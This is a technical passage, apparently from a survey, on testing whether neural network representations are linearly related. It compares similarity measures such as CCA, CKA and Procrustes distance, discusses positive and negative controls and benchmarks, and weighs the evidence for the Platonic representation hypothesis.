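Chen and colleagues conclude that the stitched models come close to the originals and that the smaller model limits their performance. This fits the stitch from GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium, whose loss is almost the same as the smaller model's. But the other five stitched models are clearly worse than both of their source models, so the map itself must lose something. For Pythia 70M stitched into the 160M model, the loss is 0.85 higher than the larger model's, so perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is more than twice as high.

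These losses do not contradict the theorem, because it does not cover intermediate layers or models with different predictions. Part of the loss could also come from fitting the linear map, since gradient descent on squared error learns slowly in directions with little variance, and those directions may still matter to the later layers. Solving the least-squares problem exactly would remove this uncertainty.

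Chen and colleagues also mapped representations from one model to the other and back again. For the smaller models, the round trip raised the loss by less than 1 percent. The one-way losses are better evidence of an invertible relation, because in the round trip the representation returns to its original model without passing through any of the other model's layers. A wider space can hold an exact copy of a narrower one, whatever the wider model normally represents there. The training objective also rewarded maps that undo each other.

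The average loss can hide large differences in how well individual directions transfer. Chen and colleagues took vectors that make Gemma 2 2B answer in a particular language and mapped them into the 9B model. They then set the component of the 9B model's representations along each mapped vector to a given value. For some languages, the mapped vector worked about as well as one computed in the 9B model, but for others it had almost no effect.

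## Checking the measures on pairs whose true relation is known

A low similarity score can come from the networks, from too few inputs or from a mistake in the code. One can tell these causes apart by first running the whole procedure on pairs of representations whose relation is known. A positive control is a pair for which the theorem's prediction holds exactly, and a negative control is a pair for which it fails.

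### Multiplying one model by a known matrix

Any model can supply a positive control. Given an invertible matrix B, replacing each representation f(x) with B f(x) and each unembedding g(y) with B⁻ᵀ g(y) produces a second model with the same logits, and therefore the same output probabilities. A test of the theorem should then show perfect agreement between the two models.

The response of other measures depends on how unevenly B stretches the space. B's condition number κ is the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. Filling B with random Gaussian numbers makes κ random, with a median of about 2,800 in 768 dimensions. It is better to choose the stretches, put them in a diagonal matrix S, and set B = U S Vᵀ with random rotations U and V. Whitening f beforehand makes B the only source of unequal variance.

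Procrustes distance is a useful third measure here, alongside CCA and CKA. It rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference. Let X and Y be the centered matrices of representations, each scaled so that its squared entries add up to 1. As Ding and colleagues define it, the squared distance is

min ‖Y − XR‖² = 2 − 2‖XᵀY‖_*,

where R ranges over rotations and reflections and ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. It is 0 for a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy and at most 2. The rigid map that Nelson and colleagues fitted to the two Pythia runs is the same kind of fit.

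The table gives the exact values for a whitened representation with many dimensions, when the stretches are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 to κ.

| Condition number κ | Mean CCA | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

The CKA and Procrustes columns don't indicate errors in the code, since both measures are sensitive to stretching. A mean CCA below 1 does indicate an error, most often in numerical precision. Suppose B stretches half of the directions by κ and leaves the others unchanged, and the product is stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers. The rounding error in each coordinate is proportional to that coordinate's size, which the stretched directions determine. At κ = 1,000 the canonical correlations of the unstretched directions fall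 only to 0.99, but at κ = 10,000 they fall to 0.60 and the mean CCA to 0.80. With 32-bit numbers, the same loss would require a condition number several thousand times larger.

This control can't show whether the sample is large enough, because the mean CCA of an exactly linear pair is 1 for any number of inputs. Adding noise before multiplying by B solves this. If f is white and e is independent white noise, 0.8f + 0.6e has a true canonical correlation of 0.8 with f in every direction, and a regression with a whitened target has a true R² of 0.64. In 768 dimensions, fitting on 2,000 inputs gives an R² of about 0.78 on those inputs and 0.42 on new ones. With 20,000 inputs the values are 0.65 and 0.63, and none of these R² values depend on κ.

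### Linear relations that arise in training

A matrix chosen by hand may stretch a representation in ways that training never would. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares trained networks whose true relation is also known. It uses linear autoencoders, in which one matrix compresses the input into a representation and another reconstructs the input from it. As in the softmax family, the second matrix can undo any invertible change to the representation. An invertible matrix therefore relates any two optimal solutions for the same training sample. When the networks are trained on separate samples, the relation becomes exact as the samples grow.

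Shi and colleagues accepted a pair under CKA if its score was at least 0.99. With plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs reached that score at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs reached it in the limit of unlimited data. Every pair also failed the comparisons of distances and of nearest neighbors. But when the researchers compared the projections onto the subspaces that the representations span, as CCA does, the pairs agreed reliably with 4,096 or more training examples.

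Modest stretching of the representations was enough for CKA to reject a pair. In runs close to continuous gradient descent, the largest stretch of the compressing matrix was typically only about 2.2 times the smallest. Weight decay or small initial weights made the pairs pass the CKA criterion as well. A CKA threshold can therefore accept or reject pairs with equally exact linear relations, depending on how the networks were trained.

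### Pairs that should not match

The simplest negative control is to shuffle the inputs of one network, as Murphy and colleagues did when they compared image networks with brain scans. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn this into a general procedure. They compute the score for the correct pairing and for 200 random shuffles, sort all 201 values, and take the 191st as the threshold τ. The calibrated score is

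(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

A measured mean CCA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.55 gives a calibrated score of 0.11. A perfect score remains 1. If there are so few inputs that shuffled data also score 1, the formula gives 0/0, which is appropriate because the test is uninformative.

On independent random data with 128 to 2,048 dimensions and 128 to 4,096 samples, the uncalibrated scores rose with the ratio of dimensions to samples, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. When Gröger and colleagues added a shared signal to the data, the procedure detected it more often as the signal grew stronger. The guarantee requires exchangeable samples, which is another reason to shuffle whole texts instead of single tokens. If a study reports the best match among many pairs of layers, it must repeat the search in every shuffle. Testing the theorem doesn't require this search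 because the theorem specifies the layer in advance.

Shi and colleagues give a formula for calculating the average CKA over all shuffles without shuffling. It is √(D · D′)/(n − 1), where D and D′ are the participation ratios of the two representations on the n inputs. Debiased CKA averages zero over shuffles, with a standard deviation of about √2/n. With 1,000 inputs, a debiased score of 0.01 is therefore about seven standard deviations above chance. Scoring above the shuffled control thus shows only that the two representations have something in common.

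Pairs with permuted clusters are a harder control because their output distributions are close in KL divergence even though no linear map relates their representations. The table shows what each measure should return for each control. For the permuted clusters, it uses the four-output example.

| Control | Mean CCA | Held-out R², whitened target | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
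| Rotated and rescaled copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unevenly stretched copy | 1 | 1 | below 1 | above 0 |
| Shuffled inputs | chance level | 0 or below | chance level, or 0 if debiased | approaches 2 with more inputs |
| Four permuted clusters | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Procrustes distance approaches its limit slowly as the number of inputs grows. With 768 dimensions of equal variance and 10,000 inputs, shuffled data have a squared distance of only about 1.5.

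Comparing untrained networks measures the agreement that comes from the inputs and the architecture alone. A network with random weights still passes on information about its inputs, so a linear map can usually recover part of one untrained representation from another. No single score is correct for this control, but a trained pair should score clearly higher. Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers, and that both were much less similar to untrained networks.

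Pairs of untrained language models are also a good check on the measure of output distance. Their logits are typically small, so both models assign nearly equal probability to every token. If the logits have a standard deviation of 0.1 across tokens and are unrelated between the models, the KL divergence is only about 0.01. But the squared logit distance is the sum of both models' logit variances, which is too large for the bound of Nielsen and colleagues to guarantee a positive mean CCA.

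### Matching layers across seeds

Published tests of similarity measures mostly use trained networks, whose true relation is unknown, so the right answer has to be defined in another way. Kornblith and colleagues use layer position, as Balogh and Jelasity later did for stitching. Each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same position in a network trained from a different initialization. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small convolutional networks and ten transformer encoders for translation. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, which for the transformers is a range over four readout points within a layer.

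| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| Guessing | about 11 | 8.3 |

The convolutional result is the best-known argument against CCA, but mean CCA did far worse than guessing, which suggests a systematic bias, and differences in layer size could produce one. If every position in a feature map counts as a separate neuron, the first layer has 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 neurons. With the 50,000 training images that Kornblith and colleagues used, chance alone gives any smaller layer a mean squared correlation of 0.33 with it. For a later layer of 4,096 neurons, the chance level is only about 0.08. The largest layer would then tend to get the highest CCA score, rather than the corresponding one.

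All the transformer layers have the same width, so this bias disappears. Mean CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four places. Which measure does better therefore depends on the architecture, and the last layer of a language model is closer to the transformer case.

Even without the bias, layer position is the wrong criterion for the theorem because neighboring layers may be almost linear functions of each other. The same problem arises in the stitching comparison.

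### Deleting components and comparing behavior

Ding and colleagues tested whether the measures detect a loss of information. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the distance from the original representation exceeded the typical distance between models trained with different seeds. They also trained a classifier on the remaining components to recognize the sentiment of movie reviews. With all components present, the classifier's accuracy was 80 percent.

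CKA passed the threshold only after 97 percent of the components had been removed and accuracy had fallen to 63 percent. Procrustes distance passed it with about 85 percent removed and accuracy at 70 percent, and projection-weighted CCA passed it with about 55 percent removed and accuracy at 75 percent.

Here the linear relation is known exactly, so one can calculate what each measure should return. If λᵢ is the variance of component i, then

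- mean CCA is the share of components kept, counting the deleted ones as zeros;
- squared Procrustes distance is 2 − 2√s, where s is the kept share of Σλᵢ;
- CKA is √q, where q is the kept share of Σλᵢ².

Suppose a representation has one direction of variance 100 and 63 of variance 1, and is compared with a copy that keeps only the first. Mean CCA falls to 0.016 and the squared Procrustes distance rises to 0.43, but CKA is still 0.997. Mean CCA is this low only if the sum of the canonical correlations is divided by the original 64 dimensions. Dividing by the one remaining dimension gives a perfect score, because that dimension is identical in both.

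The thresholds also depend on the similarity each measure assigns to networks trained from different seeds. Ding and colleagues compared five pairs of BERT models and found that projection-weighted CCA put the seventh layers of two networks farther apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. They count this as a failure of the measure and suggest that CCA gives too much weight to unimportant components, to which random initialization adds noise. For a test of the theorem, the result could be correct, because layers of one network may be more linearly related to each other than the same layer is across two networks, and the theorem does not cover the seventh layer of twelve.

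To replace intuition with a measurable criterion, Ding and colleagues then correlated each distance with differences in function. They took the most accurate representation in a set as the reference and checked whether representations farther from it were less accurate. The table shows the Spearman rank correlations for language models.

| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
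|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

Procrustes distance was the most consistent measure and had the highest average across the language tests (0.580, compared with 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for projection-weighted CCA). The third row is the most interesting for linear identifiability. The models had similar accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs but very different accuracy on misleading ones, and the measures partly predicted these differences from representations of ordinary sentences. Projection-weighted CCA predicted them best, so at least some of the differences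 between seeds that CCA detects are more than noise.

But equal accuracy doesn't show that two representations are linearly equivalent, because two classifiers can have the same accuracy while making entirely different mistakes.

### Twenty-four measures and no overall winner

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) applies six tests to 24 similarity measures, using graph, language and vision models. Two tests check whether models with less similar representations differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained with different amounts of label noise, different misleading shortcuts or different data augmentation. The last checks whether similarity between layers decreases as the distance between them grows.

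No measure did best in every domain. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. A measure that compares each input's nearest neighbors did best for vision. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half. The two CCA measures tested, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA, generally did worse than measures based on alignment, pairwise similarities or neighbors.

The test of individual predictions most closely matches the theorem's setting. It compares networks that differ only in their seed, correlating differences in their last hidden layers with differences in their outputs, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence). For BERT on the sentiment dataset SST-2, the rank correlation was 0.48 for CKA, 0.47 for SVCCA and 0.40 for Procrustes distance, but −0.32 for projection-weighted CCA.

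This result is weak evidence against CCA, because the data could hardly have given a meaningful score. The SST-2 validation set has 872 sentences and BERT has 768 dimensions, so at least 665 of the 768 canonical correlations equal 1, whatever the networks have learned. SST-2 also has only two classes, so the output probabilities constrain only one direction of the representation. None of the classifiers in ReSi has more classes than dimensions, so none meets the diversity condition.

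ReSi also contains two measures closely related to mean CCA. For networks of equal width, the eigenspace overlap score is the mean squared canonical correlation, apart from centering. GULP, with the setting Klabunde and colleagues chose, is a decreasing function of the same quantity. The two should therefore rank pairs almost identically, yet in the layer-distance test on BERT, one scored 0.92 and the other 0.45. Different centering or numerical errors in low-variance directions might explain the gap, and a positive control would help test these explanations.

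The tests based on predictions also assume the converse of the theorem, that networks with different outputs should have different representations, which does not follow from it. For example, doubling a model's unembeddings changes its outputs but not its representations. A measure that gives the model and its altered copy perfect similarity is therefore right, but the ReSi test would count this as an error. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that differences in predictions can come from the classifier instead of the representation.

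### A benchmark for linear identifiability

A benchmark built for the theorem would use softmax models with more outputs than dimensions, take representations only from the last layer, and provide many more inputs than dimensions. The right answer for each pair would depend on whether the two models are in the same equivalence class, meaning that an invertible matrix and its inverse transpose turn one into the other.

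In the first group, both models in each pair would belong to the same class. Some pairs would consist of a trained model and a copy multiplied by a matrix, with condition numbers ranging from 1 to 10,000. A suitable measure should give all of these pairs a perfect score. Other pairs should come from training, because the multiplied copies share every quirk of the original. For these, one could train students on a teacher's logits and use the logit distance as a graded standard. Nielsen and colleagues use this distance to derive a lower bound on a student's true mean CCA, so an estimate clearly below the bound must be wrong.

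A second group of pairs would test partial agreement. One could replace a known number of whitened directions with nonlinear functions of the input that are uncorrelated with the original representation, then multiply the result by an invertible matrix. The true mean CCA is then the share of directions that were not replaced. The benchmark should replace the highest-variance directions in some pairs and the lowest-variance ones in others. The true mean CCA would be the same in both cases, but CKA and Procrustes distance would give very different scores. Scoring each measure by its error against the true value would be stricter than using rank correlation, because a measure can rank every pair correctly and still overestimate every score.

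The benchmark also needs pairs that satisfy only part of the theorem, such as the permuted clusters from the 2025 paper by Nielsen and colleagues, the swapped unembeddings from their 2026 paper, and models with coordinates that the output layer ignores. Each pair would have separate labels for whether the outputs, the representations and the unembeddings match. d_rep should detect the swapped unembeddings, but mean CCA on the representations should miss them.

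The benchmark is circular for the copies made by multiplication, because the transformations that define the right answer are exactly the ones a linearly invariant measure ignores. Any such measure will pass if it is implemented correctly. The pairs with partial agreement are a harder test. Mean CCA, the held-out regression and SVCCA at different cut-offs would give different values on them, especially with few inputs, and none of the published benchmarks shows which comes closest to the true value.

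## Similarity that the theorem does not predict

Many of the high similarity scores in the literature come from comparisons that the linear identifiability theorem does not cover. These comparisons involve hidden layers, classifiers with few classes, models of different widths, or an image model paired with a language model. Some of this similarity may have a cause related to the theorem, but some has other causes or is an artifact of the measure.

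### Earlier layers

The theorem gives no relation between earlier layers, but Nelson and colleagues derive one from the invertibility of the later layers. At a given layer, the first network can be split into a function f, which computes the representation there, and a function h, which applies the remaining layers. The second network splits into f′ and h′ in the same way. If the two networks have equal outputs, then h(f(x)) = h′(f′(x)) for every x. If h′ is also invertible on its range, then f′(x) = T(f(x)), where T applies h and then the inverse of h′.

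In general T can be strongly nonlinear. But if neither h nor h′ stretches or shrinks the distance between nearby points by more than a factor of 1 + L, then T changes distances by at most a factor of (1 + L)². A map that nearly preserves all distances is close to a rigid map U, which only rotates, reflects and shifts. The resulting bound on the largest error is

‖f′(x) − U(f(x))‖ ≤ c · √(2L + L²) · Δ,

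where Δ is the diameter of the representation and c depends only on its number of dimensions.

The proof also requires that the remaining layers be smooth and map different vectors to different outputs, and that the representations fill a convex region. Classifiers whose representations form separate clusters violate the convexity requirement. Many language models violate the requirement that different vectors map to different outputs, because the normalization before their final linear map gives the same result for two vectors that differ only in length.

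The bound is also extremely loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so the bound is smaller than the diameter only if the later layers change distances by less than 0.14 percent. Because c grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, it exceeds 10²⁶⁸ in 768 dimensions. The true error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish how much smaller.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test. Computing the singular values of the later layers' derivatives at sampled inputs shows how much those layers stretch distances there. This can reveal a violation but can't prove that the condition holds, because the worst point may not be in the sample. Nelson and colleagues argue that common regularization methods push these singular values towards 1. Even if they were all within 10 percent of 1, the bound in three dimensions would be about 13 diameters.

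They tested the predicted trend on pairs of autoencoders with orthogonal weight matrices and two-dimensional representations of handwritten digits. They varied the slope of the activation function for negative inputs from 0 to 1. As the slope approached 1, the estimated distortion fell, and a rigid map fitted the two representations better. At a slope of 1, however, the whole network is linear with orthogonal weights, so one would expect the runs to differ by a rotation anyway.

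The argument has a gap for language models. Equal outputs determine the last layer only up to a matrix A, but Nelson and colleagues apply their result as if the last layer were determined exactly. If the remaining layers left every vector unchanged, L would be 0 and the result would imply that the two last layers differ by a rigid map, although A may stretch vectors. Treating each model's unembedding as one of its remaining layers and comparing centered logits, which are equal in both models, repairs the proof. L must then also account for any stretching by the unembedding matrix.

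Yamins and Nayebi give a different reason for earlier layers to agree. They prove that if two networks are minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task and an affine map relates their last layers, then affine maps also relate all their earlier layers. Individual neurons then correspond as well. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs, so it leaves a kink in the next layer's values where its input crosses zero. Affine maps can't remove kinks, so the kinks of the two networks must coincide. If a task requires 600 of a layer's 1,000 neurons, at least 60 percent of the layer's neurons must match. But large trained networks often have more neurons than their task requires, so few such networks may be minimal in this sense.

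Both results are compatible with high scores at earlier layers, such as the successful stitches of Bansal and colleagues, but neither predicts how high the scores should be in a real network.

### Fewer classes than dimensions

A classifier's outputs constrain only part of its representation when it has fewer classes than representation dimensions. Yet the full representations of two such classifiers can have a CKA near 1.

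Neural collapse is a common source of similarity that the theorem does not predict. It occurs when training continues after the network classifies every training image correctly. The representations of each class contract towards the class center, and the centers approach a regular arrangement in which all pairs are equally far apart. Once collapse is complete, the table of inner products between representations contains only two values, one for pairs of images from the same class and another for pairs from different classes. After centering, the tables of any two collapsed networks are proportional, so their CKA is exactly 1, even if the networks have nothing in common except the labels.

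Incomplete collapse has nearly the same effect. Suppose there are ten classes and 512 dimensions, and the class centers contribute a variance of 1 in each of nine directions. Variation within classes adds a variance of 0.01 in each of the 512 directions and is unrelated between the two networks. The CKA is then 0.975, while the mean CCA is 0.017.

Restricting CCA to the nine directions that affect the outputs would give correlations of 0.99, but this would still be weak evidence for the theorem. As with stitching, an affine map can match ten class centers whatever else the networks have learned. A better test subtracts each image's class center from its representation and then computes the canonical correlations in those nine directions. In this example, these correlations would all be 0, but they would have to be 1 if the networks' outputs were equal.

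Neural collapse may also explain why Kornblith and colleagues found a shared subspace of about ten dimensions in CIFAR-10 classifiers. This kind of agreement comes mainly from the labels.

### Models of unequal width

Marconato and colleagues extend the linear relation to models of different widths. Let G and G′ be the matrices of centered unembeddings, with one column per output. If the output probabilities are equal, so are the centered logits, which means that Gᵀf(x) = G′ᵀf′(x). Gᵀ may not be invertible, but it has a pseudoinverse (Gᵀ)⁺, which recovers every part of f(x) that affects the logits. Multiplying by it gives

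P f(x) = (Gᵀ)⁺ G′ᵀ f′(x),

where P projects onto the span of the centered unembeddings. The part of f that affects the logits is therefore a linear function of f′, and the same holds with the models exchanged. This extension still requires equal outputs, so it doesn't explain why GPT-2 models of different sizes have similar last layers.

### Image models and language models

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make a much broader claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argue that the representations of different deep networks are converging towards "a shared statistical model of reality", even when the networks process different kinds of data. They report that as image models and language models get larger, the distances between data points in their representations become more alike.

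The linear identifiability theorem cannot explain this convergence because an image model and a language model have different outputs. Their inputs also differ, since one processes a picture and the other its caption. The hypothesis also doesn't specify what kind of map should relate the representations. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes it as convergence "up to some transform" and notes that there are various ways to formalize it.

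The main evidence for the hypothesis is mutual nearest-neighbor overlap. This score is the share of an input's k nearest neighbors in one model that are also among its k nearest neighbors in the other, averaged over all inputs. For n inputs, unrelated models have an expected score of k/(n − 1), whatever their widths, which is about 0.01 for k = 10 and n = 1,024.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 images and their captions. Like Huh and colleagues, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. Both CKA and neighbor overlap rose with the language model's ability, but CKA was inflated because some models had up to eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs, and because deeper models offered more pairs of layers to take the maximum over. After calibration against shuffled inputs, the correlation with ability fell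 from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. A version of CKA that considers only short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them.

Shi and colleagues show that the calibration itself can remove the CKA trend. CKA is higher by chance for layers with a larger participation ratio. On shuffled data, the maximum therefore tends to come from those layers, even if the best real match is between other layers. If the participation ratio grows quickly with model size, calibration subtracts more from the scores of larger models. The table shows the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its highest CKA with an image model.

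| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, in the middle or at the end of the network, calibration did not change the sign of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA is limited, with only three sizes each.

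Preprocessing matters even more. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing the models. With this clipping, the correlation between model size and similarity at the middle layer of BLOOMZ was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbor overlap. When Shi and colleagues scaled each vector to length 1 without clipping, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. A few extreme values can determine whether larger models appear more or less similar, just as dominant directions can distort CKA.

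Neighbor overlap also depends on the number of inputs. A 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, discussed by Shi and colleagues, found that the overlap between image and language models collapses on large datasets. In Shi and colleagues' measurements with k = 10, the median overlap fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. With more images, the ten nearest ones are closer, so the overlap depends on finer distinctions between images. But the chance level fell even faster, and the overlap rose from about 2.3 times chance to 14 times. The decline therefore doesn't mean that the agreement was spurious.

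Scores also vary with the kind of input. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets and found that the CKA of a given pair could change considerably between datasets. The consistency of the pairs' ranking across datasets depended more on the training objective than on architecture or size. CKA can vary this way even when an exact linear map relates the two representations, because the variances change with the data. But the matrix A in the theorem is the same for all inputs. One can test this by fitting a linear map on one dataset, such as photographs of animals, and scoring it on another, such as satellite images.

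### Shared neighbors and linear maps

Two representations can have identical neighbors without a linear relation. Suppose that each input corresponds to a random angle θ, and that two networks represent it as

f(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, 0.3 cos 3θ, 0.3 sin 3θ),

f′(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ, 0.3 cos 5θ, 0.3 sin 5θ).

In both networks, the distance between two inputs always increases with the angle between them. Every input therefore has the same neighbors in the same order, and the overlap is 1 for any k. But the last two coordinates of f are uncorrelated with everything in f′, so the canonical correlations are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the mean CCA is 0.5. Giving each network more coordinates of this kind, with different frequencies and small enough amplitudes, would bring the mean CCA close to 0 without changing any neighbors.

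Conversely, an invertible linear map can change which points are neighbors. Among the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbor of (0, 0) is (1, 0). Stretching the first coordinate tenfold moves (1, 0) to (10, 0), so (0, 2) becomes the nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues prove that an input keeps its k nearest neighbors if the ratio of the distance to the next-nearest input to the distance to the k-th neighbor is greater than the map's condition number. For k = 10, the next-nearest input is typically only a few percent farther away than the tenth neighbor, so this guarantee applies to most inputs only if the map stretches all directions by nearly the same factor.

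Different training objectives can also produce representations that share neighbors but are not linearly related. In a simplified model of contrastive learning, Shi and colleagues prove that two common objectives learn distances that differ in size but have the same order. A squared distance D under one objective becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/(2t))) under the other, where t is a constant called the temperature. This function compresses long distances more than short ones.

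Such compression does not explain the differences between the image and language models that Shi and colleagues examined. They first predicted one model's squared distances from the other's with a straight line, then allowed any increasing curve. At both depths they tested, the curve explained at most about 0.1 percent more of the discrepancy than the line did, so the models' distances differ mostly on particular pairs of inputs.

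### Models that answer differently

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models on 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each of the 91 pairs of models, they computed the CKA between middle layers at the last token of each prompt. CKA averaged 0.951 on questions that the two models answered differently and 0.906 on questions that they answered alike. It was higher on the questions with different answers in 83 of the 91 pairs.

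This result doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't predict that models with different outputs have different representations. It doesn't support the theorem either, because the models have different vocabularies, the theorem doesn't cover middle layers, and models can give the same answer to a question without assigning the same probability to every token.

The difference may have more to do with how hard the questions are than with whether the models agree. CKA was 0.959 when both models were wrong, 0.935 when only one was right, and 0.897 when both were right. Two models that are both right usually give the same answer, so the questions they agree on include more easy ones. CKA was also lower on questions that most models solved (0.830) than on those that few solved (0.897). Usama and Chang suggest that attention is more diffuse on hard questions, which makes the models' representations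 more alike. They found this pattern in all six models they examined, but did not test whether it causes the similarity.

The mix of topics could also matter, because the questions came from four benchmarks with different formats. If Usama and Chang pooled them to compute these scores, two models could have a high CKA just because both distinguish the formats. The mathematics questions showed the opposite trend, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard questions and 0.89 on easy ones. The number of questions in each group also varied between pairs of models, which changes the CKA expected by chance. Drawing the same number of questions from each benchmark for both groups and using debiased CKA would remove these differences.

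### Other causes of agreement

Architecture can make networks similar before training. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that training makes initially similar representations diverge. But training may create dominant directions that differ between models, which would lower CKA even if the models shared many other directions. The untrained models might also spread their variance over more dimensions, which would raise the CKA expected by chance with only 800 inputs. Canonical correlations computed on many more inputs could distinguish between these explanations.

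Shared data are another likely cause, especially of the similarity between image and language models. A photograph of a dog and its caption have the same subject, so any two models that represent the subject will place related examples near each other. Usama and Chang also cite Li and colleagues (2025), who identify overlap between datasets and between tasks as a cause of similar representations. One could measure this effect by keeping the architecture fixed and varying how much training data two networks share.

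Training dynamics can explain why two networks sometimes agree more closely than the theorem requires. If one multiplies f by an invertible matrix B and g by B⁻ᵀ, the loss alone gives no reason to prefer one B over another. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, does give a reason. In an idealized version, the penalty applies directly to the squared lengths of the representations and unembeddings and equals

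tr(BᵀB Σ) + tr((BᵀB)⁻¹ Γ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Σ and Γ contain the average products of the coordinates of f and g. This expression depends only on BᵀB. If Σ and Γ are invertible, exactly one value of BᵀB minimizes it, which determines B up to a rotation or reflection. Two models with equal outputs that both minimize the penalty would therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection.

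Shi and colleagues prove a similar result for linear autoencoders, which compress the input with a matrix E and reconstruct it with a matrix W. Under continuous gradient descent without weight decay, EEᵀ − WᵀW keeps its initial value throughout training. Two runs that start with different values therefore stretch their representations differently, however much data they are trained on. With weight decay, the optimal representations for a given sample differ only by a rotation or reflection.

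They found signs of the same effect in nonlinear image networks whose last two layers were linear. With weight decay and 250,000 training images, the distances between inputs matched in all 96 pairs of runs, up to scale and within a tolerance fixed in advance. Without weight decay, the distances differed more between runs than the networks' outputs did.

Weight decay could explain why a rigid map fitted the two Pythia runs almost as well as a general linear map. One could test this by training some pairs of language models with weight decay and others without, then comparing pairs with similar logit distances. If weight decay is the cause, it should raise the CKA between last layers but leave the canonical correlations about the same.
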